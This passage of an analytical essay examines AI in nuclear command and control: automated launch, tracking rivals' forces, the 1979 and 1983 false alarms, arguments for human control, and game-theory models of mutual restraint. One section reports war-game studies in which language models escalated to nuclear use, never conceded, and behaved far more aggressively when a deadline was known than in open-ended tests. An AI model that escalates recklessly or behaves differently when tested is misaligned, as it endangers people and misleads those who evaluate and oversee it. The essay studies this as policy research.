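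*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that claims of automation may be more believable from autocracies known to distrust their militaries. AI Frontiers objects that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to give up an important decision to anyone or anything. That is a good reason to expect them to keep control while they are alive, but it applies less to a system that takes over only after they die.

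### Making a threat believable

A nuclear threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent a crash. Automated launch could have a similar effect, since a computer will carry out a threat regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

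Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This version didn't mention a nuclear response. They then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning.

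The nuclear threat came in two versions. In one, people kept control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In this version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Each participant in the public surveys read one version, and the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

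| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief that Russia might use them by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
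| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lower: support fell by about 9 points | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The second survey was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on belief remained, but the effect on willingness to back down became too imprecise to be statistically significant. The 2026 article reports an effect on the public's belief of over 13 points, slightly more than the paper gives for the first survey.

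Automation mattered less to the MPs than Putin's making an explicit nuclear threat. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, their average was 0.39 points higher with the human-controlled threat than with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. The nine-percentage-point drop in their support amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117.

The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. Backing down might also be easier to explain to voters when the threat comes from an unprecedented machine. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

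The scenario also favoured automation, because participants were told that the system existed and was on. A real government would have to convince its rivals of this, and it would be unlikely to show them the source code, because they might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that a state could bluff, claiming to have such a system to get the benefit without the danger.

A state would be most tempted if it were losing a conventional war, or if it had seized territory and wanted to keep others from intervening. But giving up control in this way works only if the opponent backs down. If NATO did not believe the threat, or had already ordered its aircraft into the air when Russia announced it, Russia would have given up its own chance to avoid a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to go this far.

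### Finding and destroying a rival's forces

A state that could track all of an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers might hope to destroy them before they fired, and it would have an advantage in a crisis even without attacking. States with many sensors and precise conventional weapons would gain the most against rivals with small arsenals, as the United States would against North Korea.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives some idea of how a state could use AI to find and destroy an enemy's missiles. AI Frontiers describes how Iranian forces tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead found and destroyed them. US forces used AI to track and sort targets, and struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks. But these were conventional operations in a conflict that lasted for months, and an attacker trying to eliminate a nuclear force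 would have to finish before its enemy could respond.

A strike meant to prevent retaliation would also have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and on average two launchers survive. With a 99% chance for each, the attacker would destroy all 20 about 82% of the time, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one survives to retaliate. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a good decoy might save several launchers and a break into the communications network might expose them all.

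The rival can adapt as well. Su and colleagues expect that a state worried about its second-strike force might diversify its nuclear weapons or adopt launch on warning. The attacker could then face more weapons than before it acquired the tracking system, and a rival quicker to launch them.

A future limit on using AI to track nuclear missile launchers would be tempting to break because the same software is useful in conventional war. A military could develop it to find conventional missile launchers and later use it against nuclear ones, without officials having to approve a separate programme.

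### Suspecting that the rival has already defected

A government may break a limit because it believes its rival no longer keeps to it. In 2019, Lowther wrote that Russia and China had no moral qualms to hold them back, and that competition with them might force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders had ruled out. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who wants stricter limits, also describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into their nuclear command systems. But using AI in a command system doesn't necessarily mean letting it decide on a launch.

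AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is evidence against a large, openly contracted Chinese programme to use AI in nuclear decisions, but a secret programme would not appear in published requests.

A state that knows little about its rival's forces, or believes it is behind in technology, would feel this fear most. The fear can be badly mistaken. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead. The abilities of a military AI system are much harder to estimate from outside than the size of a bomber or missile force, which intelligence agencies can count.

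Even if a state correctly suspects a rival of breaking a limit, it may not be justified in doing the same. If Russia automated its retaliation, American weapons would be just as able to survive an attack, and automating American retaliation would not make the Russian system less likely to malfunction. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, so a state can evidently deter a rival that has far more warheads. A rival's progress in tracking submarines is a more serious threat, but quieter submarines would counter it more directly than automated launch would.

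### What secrecy changes

A state can get some of these gains while hiding the violation, but others depend on its rival knowing about it. Different gains are also most tempting at different times.

| Gain | If the breach stays secret | When the temptation is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Remains in full | In a crisis |
| Assured retaliation | Reassures the state's own leaders but does not deter the enemy | In peacetime to build the system, in a crisis to switch it on |
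| More credible threats | Disappears | In a crisis or a losing war |
| Finding the rival's forces | Remains, and may grow | In peacetime for tracking, in a crisis for striking |
| Keeping up with a suspected defector | Depends on what the state copies | In peacetime, and more so in a crisis |

A secret system saves as many minutes as a public one, and the government can keep endorsing human control in public. Secrecy can even make tracking more valuable, because an enemy that learned how its submarines were being found could change their routes or make them quieter.

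The Soviet Perimeter system shows why a state might want assured retaliation even if nobody else knew of it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, explained that the system was meant to restrain Moscow's own leaders. A leader confident of retaliation after his death would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and only the Soviet leadership had to know about the system for it to have this effect.

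Deterring a decapitation strike is different, because the enemy has to know that killing the leaders won't prevent retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it signalled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If this is right, the Soviet Union gained that protection only after Perimeter was no longer secret.

A hidden system cannot make a threat more credible, so a state that wants this benefit must reveal that it has given up human control, or at least claim that it has. In Lowther and McGiffin's later design, the president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary. Secrecy might still be useful while engineers were building the system, but the government would have to disclose the system when it made the threat. A state that bluffed would publicly renounce its pledge while people still controlled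 every launch.

A state can benefit from speed and tracking in secret, so a rival has reason to worry even when it sees no sign of a breach. If the state announced automated launch, the rival would have some information, though the announcement might be false.

What a limit should cover depends partly on when a state would be tempted to break it. A state can't design and test an automated launch system in the middle of a crisis, so it has to start in peacetime, when the main pressures are long-term worries about decapitation and a rival's progress. A leader would decide whether to switch the system on when warning seemed short, his own survival was in doubt and his threats were not working. A promise about using the system would have to hold under all of that pressure, while a promise not to build it would face weaker pressure for many years.

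## Why a state may want human control for its own sake

A state has some reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons regardless of what its rivals do. If it fires its missiles because a warning system falsely reports an attack, it starts a nuclear war even if every other state has kept its promises. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes the danger from a rival's AI, which a state can reduce only if the rival cooperates, from the danger from its own AI, which it can manage by itself.

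A government might want human control because warning systems produce false alarms, machine learning systems have no real attacks to train on, leaders want to prevent any launch they did not order, or a person has to be responsible for the decision. Each reason is open to objection, and some will remain valid longer than others as AI improves.

### Two false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Accounts differ on details, but the sequence was roughly this:

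1. Test data got into the computers that handled real warnings. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software, in which an offline backup system would simulate a third world war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the more familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.
2. The test data went out for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Other parts of the nuclear command network received it too. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.
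3. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.
4. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that some 250 missiles were on their way. This figure comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, which the blog Unredacted (2012) quotes. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.
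5. Staff contacted the radar sites, which saw no missiles, and the satellites did not confirm an attack either. Eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD was confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes.

Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so some of the staff doubted the warning from the start.

Lin thinks an AI system that merged all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have reported the 1979 exercise tape as a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show in a real attack, so only someone who looks beyond the data can tell the difference. But this depends on where the software gets its data. The radar sites detected nothing in 1979, so a program connected directly to them, and not only to the central computer, could have flagged that their reports did not match the picture at headquarters.

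The Soviet alarm of September 1983 had a different cause, because real sensors misread what they saw. The usual account relies heavily on later interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov:

1. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that an American missile had taken off.
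2. It then reported four more.
3. Petrov doubted the warning. The satellite system was new, five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike, and radars on the ground showed nothing.
4. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure.
5. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov's job was to report what the system showed. The decision to launch belonged to people far above him, so Gizmodo overstates his authority when it credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack because of a "funny feeling" in his gut. But if he had reported an attack, the people above him would have had only minutes to decide.

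A program that relied on the satellites alone would have reported an attack. Making it wait for radar confirmation would have prevented this, but a state that automates its warning system usually wants to remove such delays. Engineers could also have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule that a warning of a small attack is probably an error. That rule would have worked in 1983, but it would also have treated a real attack as an error if an enemy had fired only a few missiles to kill the Soviet leaders.

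A program that took the political situation into account might have rated an attack as more likely than Petrov did. Relations with Washington were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

In a similar false alarm in October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, recorded more false alerts on 3 and 6 June 1980. GAO testified in 1985 that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It blamed lax test procedures and a faulty 46-cent chip.

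A supporter of automation could point out that people caused part of this trouble. Engineers and managers then spent over $16 million fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities. Software can also check more data in a few minutes than an officer can, and Lin accepts that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. It is hard to estimate how reliable people are from a few alarms they handled well, because another officer in Petrov's place might have reported an attack.

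This objection works against the claim that people are more reliable than machines. It is weaker against using both, because each may catch errors that the other misses. An officer can phone a radar site, for example, but that takes time. NORAD took eight minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, while Pakistan may have less than one minute to judge a missile from India.

### No real attacks to learn from

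In machine learning, engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Lin explains that this takes a lot of data, and that people can recognise a bad output only by comparing it with a known correct answer. Early-warning systems have decades of peacetime data but none from a nuclear missile attack.

Militaries can simulate attacks, but simulations rely on their designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. Training on exercises could even make an error like the one in 1979 more likely, because the program would have learned that a real attack looks like an exercise tape.

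The shortage of data is less serious for detecting launches, because missile tests and space launches produce real exhaust plumes that engineers can use to check whether a program detects a rocket. They have no comparable test of whether it can identify the start of a nuclear war, which depends on what the enemy intends. Lin considers judging intent a poor use for AI, partly because there is no clear correct answer to test its judgments against.

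This argument counts less against people, who have no experience of nuclear attack either, because they can reason without earlier examples. Petrov could ask why any country would start a war with five missiles, and he knew that his equipment was new. An AI system that could reason about unfamiliar situations would not need examples either. Language models are the obvious candidates, since their training text includes much of what people have written about nuclear strategy.

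### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

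On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that the change was unintended.

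Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Coincidentally, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games too. At least one side escalated to threatening strategic nuclear strikes in 76% of games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

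| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents pushed its already extreme moves to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

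GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without an explicit deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost to both other models. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. A military that tested this model only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

The rules encouraged some of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side won outright once its advantage was large enough. A model trying to win therefore had a reason to escalate. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. The study had not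 been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

The games also left out most of a real command system. The models had no radar data to interpret, no officers to overrule them and no launch codes to obtain. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He was more concerned about decision support, where models already advise human strategists.

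There were no human players to compare the models with. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide data on language models and not on how people behave in a crisis. They don't find the escalation surprising, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express more doubt in private meetings, but little of that doubt reaches the models' training text.

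A larger test gave much lower figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country each model advised and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats. Even Gemini, which chose nuclear use most often, did so in only 1.9% of its answers. The two studies measure different things, because Payne's study counts a game as nuclear if either side uses a weapon on any turn. But the gap suggests that the set-up greatly affects how aggressive a model appears.

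Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some disagreement was to be expected, because they used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output and changed the order of the options each time. Still, a leader who asked such a system once would see one confident recommendation and not learn that asking again might have produced a different one. For three of the models, nuclear choices became more common when the prompts included added sentences that called the situation a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

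The two studies give a government a reason to distrust a language model's advice on nuclear use, regardless of what its rivals do with their models. Neither shows that an AI component in an early-warning centre would cause a war.

### No launch without the leader's order

Leaders have a strong interest in preventing anyone else from starting a nuclear war on their behalf. Lin writes that in every known system, the leader's order passes down a human chain of command that is also supposed to stop any launch without a valid order. Automating the launch would give some power over the weapons to whoever writes the software, maintains the sensors or breaks into the network. If NORAD's computers had been able to launch missiles by themselves in 1979, the test data might have started a war.

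Autocrats have this interest as much as elected leaders do. Any leader may worry about an accident or a reckless general, and a dictator may also fear that officers will use the weapons against him or seize them in a coup. The Chinese and Russian statements on human control each stress oversight from the top or preventing unauthorised actions, which suits a government that puts central authority first.

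The Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's 2022 law were both meant for when the leader was dead or the command system was under attack, so they do not necessarily contradict this.

A harder objection is that machines may be more obedient than people. A leader who doubts that his missile crews would fire could replace them with software and keep the launch decision for himself. This would not break the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, but nobody would be left to refuse an order from a leader who was drunk or had lost his mind. The wish for control therefore gives a leader good reason to keep the launch decision, but little reason to keep other people in the chain of command.

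It can even be a reason to use more AI. Lin suggests that software could continuously check the records of people with access to nuclear weapons and flag problems for human review. It could also help guards identify these people, for example by the way they walk.

### A person who can answer for the decision

Military and political leaders often say that a person must be responsible for the use of force. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as Shanahan reports. China's white paper says that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility". Russia regards the human decision-maker as responsible for a decision to use force, according to the Arms Control Association.

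A machine cannot lose an election, stand trial or regret what it has done. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that people increasingly see AI systems as human, although these systems only imitate judgment. Leaders who made this mistake might hold the system responsible for a war, which would let them "off the moral hook". Lin adds that a person who does not really fear nuclear war is probably a bad choice to make decisions about it.

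Responsibility matters mainly before a nuclear war, because someone who expects to be responsible for millions of deaths may hesitate and ask more questions. Afterward, there might be no courts or voters left to hold anyone responsible.

But a leader who had switched on an automatic system, or approved a machine's recommendation within seconds, could still accept responsibility for the result. The argument therefore requires a responsible person, but not one who understands the situation.

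### How long each reason would last

| Reason for human control | Effect of better AI | What else could weaken it | What it helps to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Weakens it | Pressure to launch within minutes | Warning, assessment and the launch decision |
| No real attacks to learn from | Weakens it if models come to need fewer examples | Too much confidence in simulations | Mainly threat assessment |
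| Leader's control | Little direct effect | Fear of decapitation | The launch decision |
| Human responsibility | Little direct effect | Leaders who want to shift the blame | The launch decision, at least formally |

These reasons give a state little incentive to limit AI outside NC3 that tracks a rival's submarines or missile launchers. If such a system makes a mistake in peacetime, its owner may lose track of a submarine, but the leader keeps his authority over his own weapons. A state that favours human control for its own sake could therefore still want the best tracking software it can get.

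Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work. A government that kept people in charge only because machines made mistakes would have to reconsider whenever the machines improved. Shanahan does not think better performance settles the matter, because he believes machines cannot replicate moral judgment or an understanding of context. That belief is a prediction about technology and could be wrong.

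But the improvement would have to be very large. If an automated system had a one in a thousand chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If all nine nuclear-armed states had such a system and the errors were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36%. Nobody knows how often human decision-makers would make the same mistake, so this does not prove that people are safer. But engineers could hardly show that a system was that reliable, because they have no real attacks to test it on and measuring such a low error rate in operation could take a thousand years.

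The reasons based on political authority would apply even to an AI system that never made errors, because it would hold no office and citizens or party officials could not remove it for a decision they opposed. Better AI could still affect these reasons indirectly, since a leader who trusted a system completely would find it easier to treat its actions as his own.

A more general objection is that states keep promises of human control only while doing so puts them at little disadvantage. Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) welcomed the American commitment of 2022 but called such commitments "time and circumstance dependent". The US military felt no need for AI-enabled nuclear weapons at the time, partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026. Its survival through a change of president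 is some evidence of durability, but it had not yet faced the hardest test, a rival openly automating its nuclear forces.

### Doctrine, locks and law

A government that expects to be tempted to give up human control can make it harder to change its mind later. The easiest way is to write human control into its doctrine, as the United States did in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Officers then know what to train for, and engineers know what to design. But the current president can depart from the doctrine in a crisis, and the next one can replace it.

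Doctrine can also separate riskier uses of AI from safer ones. Lin considers a use less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, and people have time to review the output and a clear correct answer to check it against. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and someone can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions, but judging whether an attack is under way meets hardly any in a state that plans to launch on warning.

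The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons show how officials can set such a restriction aside. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver would not cancel the promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, which is in a separate policy. But if a nuclear rule had a similar exception, officials would probably use it in the kind of emergency the rule was written for.

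Technical barriers are harder to remove quickly. Engineers can fit the weapons with electronic locks and design warning software with no connection to the equipment that sends launch orders. A president who changed his mind during a crisis could not get that connection built in an afternoon, though he could over several years, perhaps as part of a modernisation programme that few people outside the military would notice.

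A statute is more public, and in the United States Congress must act to change one. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI "should not compromise" certain principles. One of them is "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association quotes it.

This covers less than the posture review does, because it deals only with carrying out a president's decision and not with the warnings and assessments that inform it. Software could still replace the staff who check an alarm. But it does address the problem of the obedient machine, since it calls for people to act after the president has decided. "Should not" is weaker than a prohibition, and the sentence sets no penalty and withholds no money.

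In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a stricter proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A spending ban would have given Congress and its auditors something definite to enforce, although "meaningful" would have needed a definition.

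Statutes are less useful where the leader controls the parliament, because he can have them changed whenever he likes. A leader like Kim Jong Un could bind himself more firmly through the design of his weapons. He would have a selfish reason to do so, since a lock that keeps a computer from launching a missile can also stop a disloyal general from launching one.

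## When one state's restraint depends on its rival's

A government may have its own good reasons for keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still abandon the policy if a rival does. Its restraint is conditional if it would drop the limit once it believed the rival was not restrained, and unconditional if it would keep the limit whatever the rival did. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of restraint a government has while its rival also holds back, and the government itself may not know, because it has never had to choose.

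### A model with two states

A small model makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. It is an illustration with made-up numbers. Two rival states each choose whether to restrain themselves or to automate, which here means using AI in a way that a limit would rule out. Four quantities describe the choice for one of them:

- K is the loss the state expects to bring on itself by automating, for example by launching on a false alarm.
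- B_R is its gain from automating if the rival restrains itself.
- B_A is its gain from automating if the rival automates too.
- H is the harm it suffers if the rival automates, for example from the rival's false alarms.

If mutual restraint counts as zero, the state's results are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −H |
| State automates | B_R − K | B_A − K − H |

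If its rival is restrained, a state is better off automating when B_R is greater than K. If its rival has automated, the condition is that B_A is greater than K. H appears in both entries of the right-hand column, so it cancels out.

A state's reason to copy a rival's automation therefore has to come from B_A, which covers whatever the state could protect or win back by automating, such as its ability to retaliate. Being endangered by the rival's automation is not in itself a reason to copy it. H does affect how much the state wants an agreement, because it measures what the state would gain if the rival stopped.

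The next table sets K at 10 and H at 20 and varies the gains.

| Gains from automating | Both restrain | Only this state automates | Only the rival automates | Both automate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_R = 2, B_A = 6 | 0 | −8 | −20 | −24 | Unconditional restraint |
| B_R = 2, B_A = 15 | 0 | −8 | −20 | −15 | Conditional restraint |
| B_R = 12, B_A = 15 | 0 | 2 | −20 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |

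With gains of 2 and 6, the harm to the state from automating outweighs the gain whatever the rival does, so the state can decide whether to automate without knowing anything about the rival. It would be much better off if the rival restrained itself, but automating in response to a rival that has automated would lower its payoff from −20 to −24.

With gains of 2 and 15, a state's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If both states are in this position, they can settle into mutual restraint or mutual automation, and neither would want to abandon either arrangement on its own. Each state's choice then depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. Its expected gain from automating is 2p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 13p, and its expected loss is 10. It should restrain itself if p is at least 5/13, or about 38%.

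So even a conditional state can hold back while thinking that its rival is probably cheating. How much doubt it can tolerate depends on the stakes. If B_A were 30 instead of 15, it would need to be about 71% confident that its rival was also holding back.

With gains of 12 and 15, each state does better by automating whether or not its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both automate they end up at −15 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. Knowing for certain that the rival is keeping its promise does not remove the temptation to cheat, because the state would still gain 2 by cheating.

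### When the choice comes up again and again

States in a prisoner's dilemma may still restrain themselves if they expect to face each other for a long time. Suppose each state holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then automates permanently. A state that cheats undetected for m periods gains 2 in each. After that, both sides automate, and the state that cheated gets −15 in every period.

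The state also cares less about the distant future. A discount factor d of 0.9 means that a loss in the next period counts for 90% of the same loss now. The total value of cheating is then

[2(1 − d^m) − 15d^m] / (1 − d)

Permanent restraint is worth 0, so it holds if this total is zero or less, which happens when d^m is at least 2/17. At d = 0.9, restraint holds even if cheating stays hidden for 20 periods.

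That margin is generous, but it shrinks quickly. A leader who expects to be overthrown or killed soon might have a discount factor of 0.5, which would lower the limit to 3 periods. If cheating brought in 10 per period instead of 2, the limit at d = 0.9 would be 8 periods. How fast a rival could detect cheating depends on verification.

H matters again here because a state caught cheating then faces a rival that has automated too. If H were 5 instead of 20, mutual automation would be worth 0, the same as mutual restraint, so a state caught cheating would be no worse off than if both had kept to the agreement.

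A threat to automate if a rival cheats is believable only from a state that would gain by carrying it out. A state whose restraint is unconditional would hurt itself by automating in response, so it has to threaten something else, such as sanctions or more submarines. It also has a motive to pretend that its restraint is conditional, so a government's public warning that it will match its rivals is weak evidence of what it would do.

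### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that want the same thing may fail to get it. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The paper compares two games that correspond to the last two rows of the table.

One game is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would most like to catch the stag with the others, then to chase a rabbit while the others wait, then for everyone to chase rabbits, and least of all to wait alone. The state with gains of 2 and 15 ranks its results in the same order: 0, −8, −15 and −20. The other is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a hunter would prefer the rabbit even if he knew that everyone else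 would stay.

Jervis argues that inspection can ease the problem when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only by exposing cheating sooner. Jervis also suggests splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other before going further and loses little if the other cheats.

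Governments can also miss the best outcome because they never consider it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have wasted money. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without considering that neither country might. The claim that the United States must automate because China will do so anyway also leaves out the possibility that neither will.

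Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, meaning the fear of losing out by cooperating while the other side cheats. This seems to conflict with the model, where H cancels out, but H includes only harm that a state could not have avoided by cheating too. A country that loses territory because only its neighbour built tanks could have kept it by building tanks as well, so that loss belongs in B_A. If a neighbour's launch computer malfunctions, owning a similar computer is no help, so that danger belongs in H.

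### Risks from a state's own AI and from other states'

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin distinguishes the risks of a rival's AI from the risks of a state's own AI by who can remove them. If a rival uses AI to find a state's submarines, only the rival can remove that risk by giving up the system. Every nuclear-armed state has the same worry about its own rivals, so in practice they would all have to accept limits. Lin does not expect them to, because he considers such limits unverifiable and thinks states would be giving up useful technology. A state can deal with the risks of its own AI, such as warning software that gives its leaders false confidence, without such an agreement.

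Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a rival could also use AI to disrupt a state's command system, feed false information to its decision-makers, or make its nuclear forces less effective or less likely to survive. He lists allies' use of AI separately.

In the model, the risks from a state's own AI make up K, and those from a rival's AI appear mainly in H. Lin is right that a state can avoid K on its own, but the rival AI that raises H may also raise B_A. For example, a rival that learned to find a state's missile launchers would endanger that state and give it a new reason to launch quickly. The state could still restrain itself without an agreement, but it would be less willing to.

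### Three uses of AI

The model gives different results for the launch decision, for the functions that inform it, and for AI outside NC3 that searches for a rival's forces. The sizes in this table are rough judgements.

| Use of AI | Loss from own automation (K) | Gain if rival restrains (B_R) | Gain if rival automates (B_A) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | Very large | Small | Small, if the state's forces can survive an attack | Unconditional restraint |
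| Warning and decision support | Depends on the design | Moderate | Larger, if the rival can attack faster | Conditional restraint on the risky uses |
| Hunting a rival's forces | Small | Large | Large | Prisoner's dilemma |

If a rival automates its launch decisions, a state's own forces do not become easier to destroy, so B_A is barely larger than B_R, while K includes a nuclear war that nobody chose. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) judges that the risks of reducing people's role in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but he wants the US military to use AI to understand how conflicts escalate.

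Better technology could change this result by lowering K. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons only until the technology is better understood and proven. Horowitz also expects, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that AI's effect on stability may change as militaries gain experience with it. If K fell from 10 to 5, the state with gains of 2 and 6, which had restrained itself unconditionally, would do so only if it were at least 25% confident that its rival was restrained.

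Coercion, the subject of *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), works differently. A state that automates its threats wants to be the only one to do so, because two such states could head for a war that neither can stop. With B_R at 12 and B_A at 6, the result is a game of chicken in which automating alone is worth 2 and mutual automation is the worst result at −24. Proof that the rival was restrained would make cheating more tempting, because the rival could still back down.

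The gain from such a threat is probably smaller in practice. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation is hard to show to an opponent before a war, so a state could give up control without the other side knowing.

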